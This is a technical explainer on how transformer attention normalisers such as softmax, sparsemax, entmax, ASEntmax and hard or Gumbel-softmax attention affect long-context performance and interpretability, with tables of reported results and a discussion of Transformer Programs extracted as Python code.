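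YaRN (2023) adjusts a model's position encoding for longer texts and also sharpens its attention. For a context s times as long, it multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 ln s + 1, so the logits grow by the square of that factor. A fourfold extension multiplies the logits by 1.30, equivalent to a temperature of 0.77. This increases a head's spread of 5.69 by 1.7, slightly more than the 1.4 (ln 4) needed to offset four times as many tokens.

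Not every model includes such a correction. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 has YaRN built in, but Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 do not. Olmo 3 applies YaRN only in the 8 of its 32 layers that attend to the whole context. The other 24 use a sliding window, where dispersion stops increasing once the window is full.

Scaling the logits is popular partly because it is easy to add. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on an open model for tabular data, points out that alternatives to softmax need specialised code and don't work with FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention. Nakanishi's method only multiplies each query by a number.

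Sharper attention isn't always better on long texts, though. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) kept YaRN's position adjustment but cancelled the multiplier that sharpens attention. This improved results for a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts of 512,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-2B also did best with this setting. Qwen3.5 has gated attention, so the result may not apply to ordinary softmax models, but it suggests a temperature correction needs testing on each model.

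### Testing circuits at several lengths

Veličković and colleagues observe that the heads in published circuits always look sharp on inputs like the model's training data. Researchers often find these circuits using short prompts, and softmax produces sharp attention most easily when the prompt is short.

Suppose a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small gives the correct name the average weight of 0.59 in a sentence of 14 tokens and divides the rest evenly. The name's logit is then 2.9 above the others. If that gap stayed the same in a text of 1,000 tokens, which fits GPT-2's context, the name's weight would fall to 1.8%. Under the same assumptions, an induction head with a weight of 0.9 on its target among 100 tokens would have a weight of 0.08 on it among 10,000. These figures are only illustrations, because real texts would change the logits and a sink may already hold much of the remaining weight.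 But they show that "this head selects the name" may describe the head at only one length.

A better test keeps the task the same, adds more and more irrelevant text, and measures the weight on the target and the circuit's faithfulness at each length. Reporting the gap between the target's logit and the others also helps, because readers can use it to predict how the weight should change with length if the added tokens' logits are similar to the other non-target logits.

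A head can disperse and still provide the right answer, so measuring its attention weights alone isn't enough. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that solves FIRST perfectly on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, even though its weight on the first symbol falls as the string grows. All the other tokens have values of exactly zero, so the correct signal weakens but nothing counteracts it. Chiang and Cholak consider exact zeros unlikely in trained models, where many small contributions can add up to a wrong answer.

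A head can lose sharpness even within a long context window. Veličković and colleagues point out that the relevant limit is the size of the largest problem in the head's training, which may be much smaller than the longest text. A model trained on 100,000-token documents may never have had to find the maximum of more than 50 numbers, so the attention of its head for that task could disperse on a list of 500.

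## Sparsemax and entmax, which give attention exact zeros

Sparsemax and entmax are normalisers that can replace softmax and give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so an attention map shows which tokens contributed to a head's output and which did not. Transformers trained with entmax do about as well as softmax models on short texts and often better on long ones, but the gain depends heavily on how a model encodes position and scales its logits.

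### Sparsemax as a projection

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define sparsemax as the set of weights closest to the logits:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\ \|p - z\|^2 \quad \text{with } p_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j p_j = 1$$

With three tokens, the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner gives all the weight to one token. The logits can be any three numbers, so they usually lie outside the triangle, and sparsemax returns the nearest point on it. That point is often on an edge, where one weight is zero, or at a corner, where two are. For any number of tokens, the set of possible weights is called the probability simplex, and sparsemax projects the logits onto it.

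In practice, the projection subtracts the same threshold τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_j = \max(0,\ z_j - \tau)$$

The threshold has to make the weights sum to 1. A short procedure finds it:

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th logit is greater than the sum of the top k logits. These k tokens are the support, the ones that will have nonzero weight.
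3. Subtract 1 from the sum of the top k logits and divide by k. The result is τ.

For logits of 1.5, 1 and 0, the test in step 2 holds for k = 1 (2.5 > 1.5) and k = 2 (3 > 2.5) but fails for k = 3 (1 < 2.5), so two tokens keep nonzero weight. The threshold is (2.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Sparsemax gives a token all the weight once its logit is at least 1 above the next highest. Softmax only approaches this result as the temperature falls to zero. In the "green tea and green" example, "tea" has a logit of 3 and the next highest is 1, so sparsemax gives "tea" a weight of exactly 1, compared with 0.76 under softmax. Near-ties are still a problem, because sparsemax gives two tokens with logits 0.1 apart weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

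### Which tokens the gradient reaches

During training, a head learns from how a small change in each logit would affect its weights. As long as the support S stays the same, Martins and Astudillo's result for sparsemax amounts to

$$\mathrm{d}p_j = \mathrm{d}z_j - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\mathrm{d}z_k \quad \text{for } j \in S, \qquad \mathrm{d}p_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In the example, raising the first logit from 1.5 to 1.6 changes the weights to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Raising the third logit from 0 to 0.1 instead doesn't change the weights, because it is still below the threshold of 0.75.

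The logit of a token with zero attention weight gets no gradient. If a head wrongly ignores a token, that example gives no direct signal to raise the token's logit. The token can still gain weight later, because all the logits come from the same query and key matrices, which keep changing during training. When a single token has all the weight, its logit gets no gradient either, so the example provides no signal about where the head should attend.

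The gradient that does get through can be stronger. In a softmax model with L layers and a text of n tokens, the number of paths the gradient can take from one token to another grows like n^L, which dilutes it. If each head gives weight to only s tokens, the number grows like s^L. Vasylenko and colleagues trained eight-layer models to copy tokens across sequences of 256 and measured gradients up to six times as large with entmax as with softmax. With entmax, fewer than five tokens on average stayed active in the first layer.

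### The entmax family

Entmax has an adjustable parameter, α, that covers the range from softmax to sparsemax and beyond. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, define its weights as those that maximise the average logit plus a generalised entropy:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z) = \arg\max_p\ \sum_j p_j z_j + H_\alpha(p), \qquad H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right)$$

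At α = 1, the formula for H_α has the ordinary entropy as its limit, and the result is softmax. At α = 2, the entropy term becomes half of 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, and the result is sparsemax. For any α above 1, the solution again has a threshold:

$$p_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The most common choice is α = 1.5, which halves the logits, subtracts the threshold and squares what is left. For logits of 1.5, 1 and 0, the halved values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the threshold is −0.069. Squaring the differences gives attention weights of 0.671, 0.324 and 0.005.

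| Normaliser | α | Weights | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 2.6 |
| 1.5-entmax | 1.5 | 0.671, 0.324, 0.005 | 1.9 |
| Sparsemax | 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.8 |

The third token only just keeps its weight under 1.5-entmax. With a logit of −0.15 instead of 0, its weight would be exactly zero.

One formula describes the gradient for the whole family:

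$$\mathrm{d}p_j = s_j\left(\mathrm{d}z_j - \frac{\sum_k s_k\,\mathrm{d}z_k}{\sum_k s_k}\right), \qquad s_j = p_j^{\,2-\alpha} \text{ if } p_j > 0,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

For softmax, s_j is the attention weight. For sparsemax, it is 1 for every token in the support and 0 for the rest, so a token's gradient drops abruptly to zero when the token leaves the support. For 1.5-entmax, s_j is the square root of the weight, so it shrinks gradually to zero as the weight does.

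Top-k attention, a cruder method, keeps the k highest logits and applies softmax to those. When a token rises from rank k + 1 to rank k, its weight jumps from zero to a value that may be large. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADASPLASH-2* that such jumps can make training unstable, whereas entmax weights change continuously with the logits.

A larger α isn't always better. Vasylenko and colleagues tested many values on the list task from the previous section, with these results at the longest length:

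| Normaliser | Accuracy with 4,096 items |
|---|---|
| Softmax, standard scaling | 24.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.0004 | 43.4% |
| 1.5-entmax | 36.8% |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 44.6% |
| α = 16 | 53.4% |
| α = 32 | 41.7% |
| α = 64 | 28.1% |

They attribute the decline above 16 to heads that give one token all the weight too early in training and then receive no gradient. The control in the second row, softmax at a very low temperature, comes within about one percentage point of sparsemax, so on this task much of the improvement over ordinary softmax seems to come from sharper weights rather than exact zeros.

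### The gap in logits that produces zeros

Under softmax, any token added to a text takes some weight from the others, but under entmax, a new token whose logit is below the threshold leaves the other weights unchanged. A head can therefore avoid the dispersion described in the previous section if the relevant tokens have high enough logits.

Suppose k relevant tokens share the highest logit and all other tokens are lower by Δ. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that the k tokens get a weight of 1/k each, and the rest get zero, when

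$$\Delta \ge \frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

This condition does not depend on the length of the text. The table compares it with the gap softmax needs to put 90% of its weight on the same tokens in a text of 100,000 tokens.

| Relevant tokens | Sparsemax | 1.5-entmax | Softmax, for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 9.1 |

Entmax can therefore suit heads that average over a group as well as heads that pick one token. A head that counts 100 matching words needs to score them only 0.2 above everything else to give the rest of the text zero weight. But the same sensitivity can exclude tokens that should be included. If the 100 logits vary slightly, sparsemax drops any token that is 0.01 or more below the average of the tokens it keeps, while softmax would hardly change its weight.

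Using entmax doesn't by itself make a head sparse. When the gap is too small, entmax gives weight to the irrelevant tokens too. Suppose one token's score is 1 above all the others, half the gap that 1.5-entmax needs. Its weight is 0.28 in a text of 1,000 tokens and approaches 0.25 as the text grows, while the remaining three quarters is spread over more and more tokens. The head has no zeros and a very large effective number of tokens. Softmax would do worse, giving the top token 0.003 at 1,000 tokens.

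### Heads that learn their own α

Some heads pick out a word and others combine a phrase, so a single α may not suit them all. Correia and colleagues let each head learn its own α, between 1 and 2. They worked out how the attention weights change with small changes in α, so they could train it along with the rest of the model.

They tested this on translation, using a transformer with a six-layer encoder that reads the source sentence and a six-layer decoder that writes the translation. The model has three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, from the translation to the source, and within the translation so far. Each kind has eight heads in each of six layers, so the model learned 144 values of α, one per head.

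| Translation | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

Models with learned α scored higher than softmax models by less than 0.2 BLEU points on three language pairs and by 0.9 on the fourth, so exact zeros did not reduce translation quality here. However, the models with learned α trained at 75% of the speed of softmax models.

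In the English-to-German model, Correia and colleagues found that the heads that read the source sentence fell into two groups, one with α close to 2 and one between 1 and 1.5. Decoder heads attended more densely and did not split this way. Correia and colleagues suggest that discarding tokens is riskier for a decoder because it sees only the part of the translation written so far. Heads in the last layers also attended more densely on average than those in the first.

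Most heads first became denser, as their α fell from a random starting value for roughly the first thousand training steps. Some then reversed direction. In one head in the encoder's second layer, α fell to about 1.3 and then rose to near 2, making the head one of the sparsest in the model. Broad attention may be more useful before a head has learned which tokens to attend to. This fits with excluded tokens receiving no gradient.

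Three roles stood out in the attention maps:

| Role | Learned α | Measure | Learned-α model | Softmax model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | 1.91 in the most confident head | Median weight on that token | 95.9% (four heads) | 93.5% (three heads) |
| Join the pieces of a split word | 1.91 | Best score for weight kept within a word | 89.8% | Below 80% |
| Link a question word to the question mark | 1.05 | Average weight on the question mark | 99.5% | 98.5% |

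The word-joining head, in the first layer, usually attends to the current token. When that token is a fragment of a word or part of a hyphenated phrase, the head spreads its weight over two or three neighbouring tokens, so later layers can work with something closer to whole words. Researchers noticed this head because of its high α, so learned values of α can help them decide which heads to inspect.

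The question head shows that α and sharpness are separate properties. Its α of 1.05 makes it almost a softmax head, yet it puts 99.5% of its weight on one token when the current word is a question word, because its query and key matrices produce a large enough gap between scores. When a sentence has no question mark, it spreads its weight over other words. The number of tokens that receive weight can also vary a good deal in a head with a fixed α. One head with an α of 1.33 gave weight to far fewer tokens in a sentence containing "a sexually transmitted disease" than in another sentence of similar length.

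Exact zeros make attention maps easier to read, but mostly by a small amount. The softmax model already had heads for the previous token and for questions, and exact zeros raised their attention weights by only a few percentage points. The word-joining head is the clearest gain. Correia and colleagues also found that heads within a layer disagreed more about where to attend than in the softmax model, which makes their roles easier to tell apart. However, they inferred all these roles from attention weights without ablating any heads, and they describe their work as an analysis of how heads behave, not why the model makes a prediction. A later section covers tests of what drives predictions in text classifiers.

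### ASEntmax and the right amount of sparsity

A fixed α and temperature can make attention too sparse on long texts. With random logits, the threshold rises along with the highest logit as the text grows, and it may exclude tokens that the head used on shorter texts. Vasylenko and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive-Scalable Entmax or ASEntmax, multiplies the logits by a factor that depends on the length n:

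$$\text{ASEntmax}(z) = \alpha\text{-entmax}\big((\delta + \beta(\ln n)^{\gamma})\,z\big)$$

The experiments use α = 1.5 and δ = 1. Each head computes β and γ from the current token's vector, so the scaling can differ between tokens. A positive γ makes attention sharper as the text grows, and a negative γ makes the factor shrink towards δ. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the factor rises from 5.2 at 64 tokens to 12.1 at 65,536. With the same β and γ = −1, it falls from 1.24 to 1.09.

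The formula is a convenient approximation. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn a free multiplier at every position. Curves of the formula's form explained only 17% of the variation in these multipliers, compared with 12% for a straight line.

Their main experiments also change the position encoding to a scheme they call NAPE, in which half the heads have no position information and the other half use ALiBi's distance penalty. With entmax, this gradual penalty produces a hard limit on how far back a head can attend. If the penalty is 0.5 per token and the rest of the logit varies by at most 5.69 (the average spread in Gemma 2B), a 1.5-entmax head gives no weight to anything more than 16 tokens back. A zero in such a head may therefore mean only that the token is far away.

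### Recall at 1,024 times the training length

In the associative recall test, the model reads a list of keys and values, each two tokens long, and must then give the values for four of the keys. An answer counts only if every token is correct. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small four-layer models on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 65,536.

| Normaliser | 64 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
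|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 100% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Softmax with ASEntmax's scaling | 100% | 98.7% | 85.2% | 21.7% |
| Top-32 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 100% | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| ASEntmax | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

ASEntmax reached 95.3% at 1,024 times the training length. Neither entmax nor scaling alone accounts for this result. Entmax without scaling did worse than softmax up to 16,384 tokens, and softmax with the same scaling fell to 21.7% at the longest length. Combining them keeps the relevant tokens above the threshold and the rest below it.

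Position encoding mattered at least as much. With rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys and is the usual choice in current language models, ASEntmax scored 66.9% at twice the training length and 0.8% at four times, while softmax scored 3.1% and 0%. The reported models are the best of several training runs, and Vasylenko and colleagues generally chose when to stop training by testing at eight times the training length. The results therefore show what the method can achieve, but not how reliably ordinary training would achieve it.

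The advantage varied across three other tasks, again with training sequences of up to 64 tokens:

| Task | Length relative to training | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Top-32 | 1.5-entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4× | 99.9% | 100% | 96.8% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Copy | 64× | 85.5% | 95.8% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Reverse | 4× | 0% | 0% | 57.0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Reverse | 8× | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 56.7% |
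| Sort | 2× | 0% | 0% | 92.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sort | 4× | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |

Sparser attention did not improve copying. Scalable-Softmax did best on this task, and every head in the ASEntmax model learned a negative γ, which spreads attention out. Fixed 1.5-entmax could not adjust in this way as texts grew longer. On sorting, softmax's scores of zero are due more to the position encoding than to the normaliser. Without position encoding, softmax sorted 97.6% of lists correctly at twice the training length and 46.6% at four times, while 1.5-entmax sorted 99.9% and 66.2%.

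Several published figures conflict or look doubtful:

- The paper's text says that ASEntmax scored 96.4% on associative recall at 256 times the training length. Both its main table and its appendix give 99.0%. The 96.4% is the score for reversing at four times the training length, so the text probably repeats the wrong number.
- The results for 1.5-entmax beyond the training length begin with the same four numbers for copying and for reversing (99.0, 86.0, 28.5 and 0.2), although the test lengths differ. The appendix repeats them in both places. One set is probably a copying error, and since nothing indicates which, neither is safe to rely on.
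- The main table gives top-32 attention 6.2% on associative recall at four times the training length. In the appendix, it scores 99.9% there and drops to 6.2% only at 16 times.
- The top-32 scores for sorting come from a model without position encoding, so they are not directly comparable with the rest of the row.

This makes top-k attention look slightly worse on recall than it was, and leaves it unclear how badly plain entmax fails on copying or reversing. It doesn't affect the comparison between ASEntmax and softmax.

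### Language models with 420 million parameters

Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models on 7 billion tokens of text, with a context of 2,048 tokens, and then tested them on longer inputs. In the needle test, the model must retrieve a piece of information hidden in irrelevant text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Normaliser | Needle test, 16,000 tokens | Harder needle test, 8,000 tokens | Perplexity on scientific papers, 16,000 tokens | Needle test, 16,000 tokens, adjusted rotary encoding |
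|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8% | 0% | 12.71 | 75.6% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 75.2% | 14.8% | 12.31 | 98.0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 1.2% | 7.2% | 10.07 | 100% |
| ASEntmax | 97.4% | 25.4% | 10.01 | 94.0% |

The first three columns, which use NAPE, suggest that length scaling helps retrieval and exact zeros help perplexity. Scaling softmax raised needle retrieval from 0.8% to 75.2% but barely improved perplexity. Replacing softmax with plain entmax improved perplexity from 12.71 to 10.07 but left needle retrieval at 1.2%. ASEntmax improved both.

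Plain entmax scored 100% on the needle test and beat ASEntmax when used with rotary encoding adjusted for long texts, so its earlier failure is not a general limit. But the adjustment reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from about 30% to 20%, and the softmax model with this encoding scored zero on the harder needle test even at 1,000 tokens. Comparing normalisers under a single position encoding can therefore give a misleading ranking.

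The four normalisers performed similarly on short texts. With NAPE, ASEntmax scored 34.3% on LAMBADA, compared with 30.9% for softmax, while softmax led on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, by 65.1% to 63.8%. Three of the other tests were too hard for models of this size to show a difference.

### AdaSplash-2 and models with a billion parameters

Entmax has been slow to train at scale because its threshold is hard to compute. Softmax needs only one pass over the keys to sum its denominator, whereas entmax has to try a threshold, check whether the weights sum to 1, and adjust it, with another pass over the keys each time.

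AdaSplash-2 (Gonçalves et al.) finds the threshold faster by first sorting the logits into bins, typically eight, in the GPU's fastest memory. The bin counts give a close estimate of the threshold, and one or two more passes make it exact. AdaSplash-2 then divides the attention matrix into 64-by-64 blocks of query-key pairs and skips the blocks that contain only zeros. When more than about 60% of the blocks are empty, a training step takes no longer than with softmax in FlashAttention-2, and at very high sparsity it is more than twice as fast.

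Gonçalves and colleagues used AdaSplash-2 to train models with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, extending the context to 32,000 tokens in the last fifth of training. RULER is a set of 13 long-context tests. In the in-context learning tests, a model classifies texts after reading many labelled examples. All scores are averages.

| Position encoding | Normaliser | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens | In-context learning, 32,000 tokens | Short-text tests |
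|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Softmax | 51.4 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| Rotary | 1.5-entmax | 49.3 | 23.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 |
| NAPE | Softmax | 48.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 49.9 |
| NAPE | 1.5-entmax | 54.7 | 39.4 | 62.2 | 50.2 |

Entmax with NAPE scored highest in every column, most clearly on in-context learning, where it scored 16 points above softmax with the same encoding. With rotary encoding, entmax scored below softmax on RULER at every length. The short-text scores are almost identical, so at this scale exact zeros do not visibly hurt general performance.

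At 32,000 tokens with NAPE, entmax's largest gain over softmax on the RULER tests was in naming the most frequent words in a text, where it scored 45.8 against 3.3. That task requires combining evidence from many tokens, which entmax may do better because it can average over the relevant ones without interference from the rest. On one of the three single-needle tests, which require finding one item, entmax scored 76.0 against softmax's 98.0. These results don't fit the idea that sparse attention mainly helps a model find one item. Without the frequent-word test, entmax would lose its overall lead at this length, averaging 38.9 to softmax's 39.6.

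In the 1-billion-parameter entmax model, heads with ALiBi were sparse in every layer at every length tested, as expected from their distance limit. Heads without position information were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and became sparser on longer texts, mainly in the middle and later layers. Only the zeros in these heads are good evidence of selection by content.

### Converting a softmax model

Researchers who want to interpret an existing model would rather not train a new one from scratch. Gonçalves and colleagues replaced softmax with 1.5-entmax in every head of a 1-billion-parameter model with NAPE, then continued training. The scores are averages over nine short-text tests.

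| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original softmax model | 50 billion | 53.0 |
| Entmax substituted, no further training | 50 billion | 42.2 |
| After further training | 51 billion | 52.9 |
| After further training | 52 billion | 53.0 |
| After further training | 60 billion | 53.5 |
| Softmax throughout | 60 billion | 53.7 |
| Entmax throughout | 60 billion | 54.4 |

Replacing softmax with entmax lowered performance by 10.8 points before any further training, so the original model depended on the weights that entmax changed. Training on one billion more tokens, 2% of the original amount, recovered almost all of that drop. After 10 billion, the converted model was 0.2 points behind a model that had used softmax throughout and 0.9 behind one that had used entmax from the start.

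Conversion therefore takes little compute compared with training a new model, at least at this size. But the further training changes the model, so a circuit found in the converted version may not exist in the original. Gonçalves and colleagues call the study preliminary. They evaluated the converted model only on short texts and did not try models with rotary encoding, which may need additional steps to adapt.

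## Hard selection, and programs read from models trained with it

A head with hard attention copies from exactly one token, so a person can write a rule that describes what it does. Researchers have trained small transformers with hard attention in every head and converted them into Python programs. But hard attention is difficult to train, and a transformer that uses only this kind of attention cannot do some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s.

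### Why a hard choice blocks the gradient

A sparsemax head gets no gradient when one token has all the weight, and in hard attention one token always does. In the "green tea and green" example, the logits are 1, 3, 0 and 1, so a hard head picks "tea". If the logit of "tea" falls to 2.9, the head's output doesn't change, so training gets no signal about how to adjust the query and key matrices. The output changes abruptly, and only when another token's logit overtakes that of "tea".

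Sampling is one way round this. The head picks a token at random, using the softmax weights as probabilities, and training makes the choices that led to low error more likely. Each choice is hard, but its probability varies smoothly with the logits. If p_j is the probability of picking token j and ℓ_j is the error that follows, the gradient of the average error is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \sum_j p_j\,\ell_j\,\nabla \ln p_j$$

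In practice the model estimates this sum from a few random picks, so the estimate is noisy. When dozens of heads pick at once, it is hard to tell from a single error figure which of them picked badly.

Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in 2017, reduces this noise by replacing the hard pick with a soft approximation. It adds a random number g_j to each logit and then applies softmax at a temperature τ:

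$$w_j = \frac{e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(z_k+g_k)/\tau}}, \qquad g_j = -\ln(-\ln u_j)$$

Each u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. With this type of noise, the probability that a token ends up with the highest total is exactly its softmax weight, so "tea" wins 76% of the time. Suppose the four random numbers are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The noisy logits are then 3.25, 2.81, 0.37 and 0.52, and this time the first "green" wins:

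| Temperature | green | tea | and | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.377 | 0.326 | 0.144 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.366 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At a temperature of 3, every logit has a useful gradient, but the head blends tokens. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the head put nearly all its weight on one token, but the gradient almost vanishes. Training therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. For the models below, the temperature typically falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, or about 2.3% per pass.

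### Top-k selection in long-context models

Top-k attention is a partial form of hard selection. It applies softmax only to the k highest logits, so the kept tokens get ordinary gradients and the rest get none.

DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from 2025, uses hard selection to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. In each layer, a small, fast component called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the attention heads then apply softmax to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The selection blocks gradients to the indexer, so DeepSeek trains it separately to predict how much attention the heads would give each token.

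In a text of 100,000 tokens, a reader can see from this shortlist of 2,048 that the other 97,952 tokens had a weight of exactly zero in that layer, but not which of the 2,048 mattered. All heads in a layer share the list, and each can spread its weight evenly over it or concentrate on one token, so a head's effective number of tokens can be anything from 1 to 2,048. An excluded token can still influence the output, because a token on the list may carry information copied from it in an earlier layer.

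### How a Transformer Program works

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes transformers designed to convert exactly into readable code. The design restricts every part of the model to operations with an equivalent in RASP, a programming language whose instructions a transformer can carry out.

In an ordinary transformer, heads add their outputs to one shared vector, where different pieces of information overlap. A Transformer Program instead gives each token a set of named variables, each with its own section of the vector. Each token starts with two variables, its identity and its position. Every head adds a new variable and leaves the old ones unchanged. A variable can take only a fixed number of values, such as ten.

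Each head learns which variables to use as its query, key and value. It also learns a matching rule, a table that assigns exactly one key value to each query value. The head attends to the nearest token whose key has the assigned value, or to the start of the text if no token matches. It has to copy from a single token because an average of "a" and "b" is not a permitted value.

One program with two heads completes sequences of letters and numbers. If the last letter appeared earlier in the sequence, the program must output the number that followed it, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1.

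| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable written by the first head | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The first head's rule matches each position to the one before it, so the head stores the previous token in a new variable. The second head's rule matches the token "a" to positions where this variable is "a". At the last "a", the second head attends to the "1" that followed an earlier "a" and copies it. This induction mechanism is also found in ordinary transformers, but here the matching tables fully explain why each head attends where it does.

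Heads that only copy can't count matches, so a second type of head adds up a number from every matching token. If that number is 1 for every token, the sum is the number of matches. Softmax attention would return an average instead of this sum, which Friedman and colleagues built into the architecture by hand. The layers that process each token separately become lookup tables that read two variables and write a third. With eight possible values per variable, such a table has 64 rows. Finally, a classifier adds up each possible answer's score from all the variables and picks the highest.

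During training, Gumbel-softmax replaces each choice of variable, matching rule and attended token. Afterwards, the model keeps the most probable option for each choice, and a script writes the result as Python, with each matching rule as a function made of if-statements. The code computes the same function as the final hard network, so it is faithful by construction, and no ablation is needed to confirm this.

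Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) work in the opposite direction in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, writing a program by hand and compiling it into a transformer with discrete attention. They therefore know in advance what every connection does. Their method shows what such a network could compute, but it can't reveal a solution that nobody wrote, as a Transformer Program can.

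### Performance and readability of the first programs

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The programs were over 99% accurate on five tasks, including sorting, reversing a string and checking brackets. Accuracy was 98.4% on a task that compares how often letters occur, and 75.7% on listing letters from most to least frequent. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols.

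The programs also performed reasonably well on a language task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The best program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer and 66.2 for guessing each word's most common label. In the code, a preposition such as "at" before a word made the program more likely to label that word a place.

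Some of the learned programs were readable but complicated. The best one for sorting used three layers with eight heads each, while people have written sorting programs in RASP that need only two layers and one head. A smaller learned sorting program, about 300 lines long, relied partly on rules of thumb. One of its heads attended to a 1 when filling early positions in the sorted list and to a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest understanding larger programs as collections of readable features rather than as single algorithms.

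### Token accuracy and whole answers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks and checked whether the entire answer was correct, whereas earlier work had reported the share of correct tokens. The first two columns of numbers are for the best original models, and the third is for the best models after changes to the training data or setup.

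| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers | Correct answers after changes | Wrong answer found after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (count each value) | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Double histogram (compare counts) | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No |
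| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The original addition program got three quarters of its tokens right but fewer than 3% of its sums. Part of the gap arises because token accuracy for addition and frequency ranking also counts filler symbols in unused answer positions. The improvement in frequency ranking is hard to interpret because the later model was larger and had more training data, its test included more ties, and its score comes from the soft network, not the extracted program.

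To look for wrong answers, Lee and colleagues ran some programs on every possible input up to a certain length and checked others with a logic solver, which searches for an input where the program's output breaks the task's rules. Both methods are practical only on small inputs. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on sequences of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours on sequences of eight.

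### Errors found by reading the code

The histogram program had a perfect test score, but the solver found an input on which it failed. Given seven copies of the number 4, the program should output 7 at every position, and it output 6. The code showed that the counting head had correctly found seven matches. But the classifier could only output numbers from 1 to 6, because no training example had required a 7.

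Lee and colleagues then tested another histogram model, with the same layout, on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42, all with a value that occurred six or seven times. The missing label can't explain every failure, since 6 was an available answer. It isn't surprising that sampling missed these failures, since a test of 2,000 sequences would miss all 42 about 78% of the time if all sequences were equally likely.

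They retrained the model from scratch with more examples of high counts, using five random starting points. In their hard form, all five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. Reading the program led to a specific diagnosis and helped them produce a repair they could check completely, which heat maps of attention weights rarely allow.

Frequency ranking was much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should list 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. A counting head had correctly found four 4s. The error arose when the classifier added up the scores for the second position:

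| Source of the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

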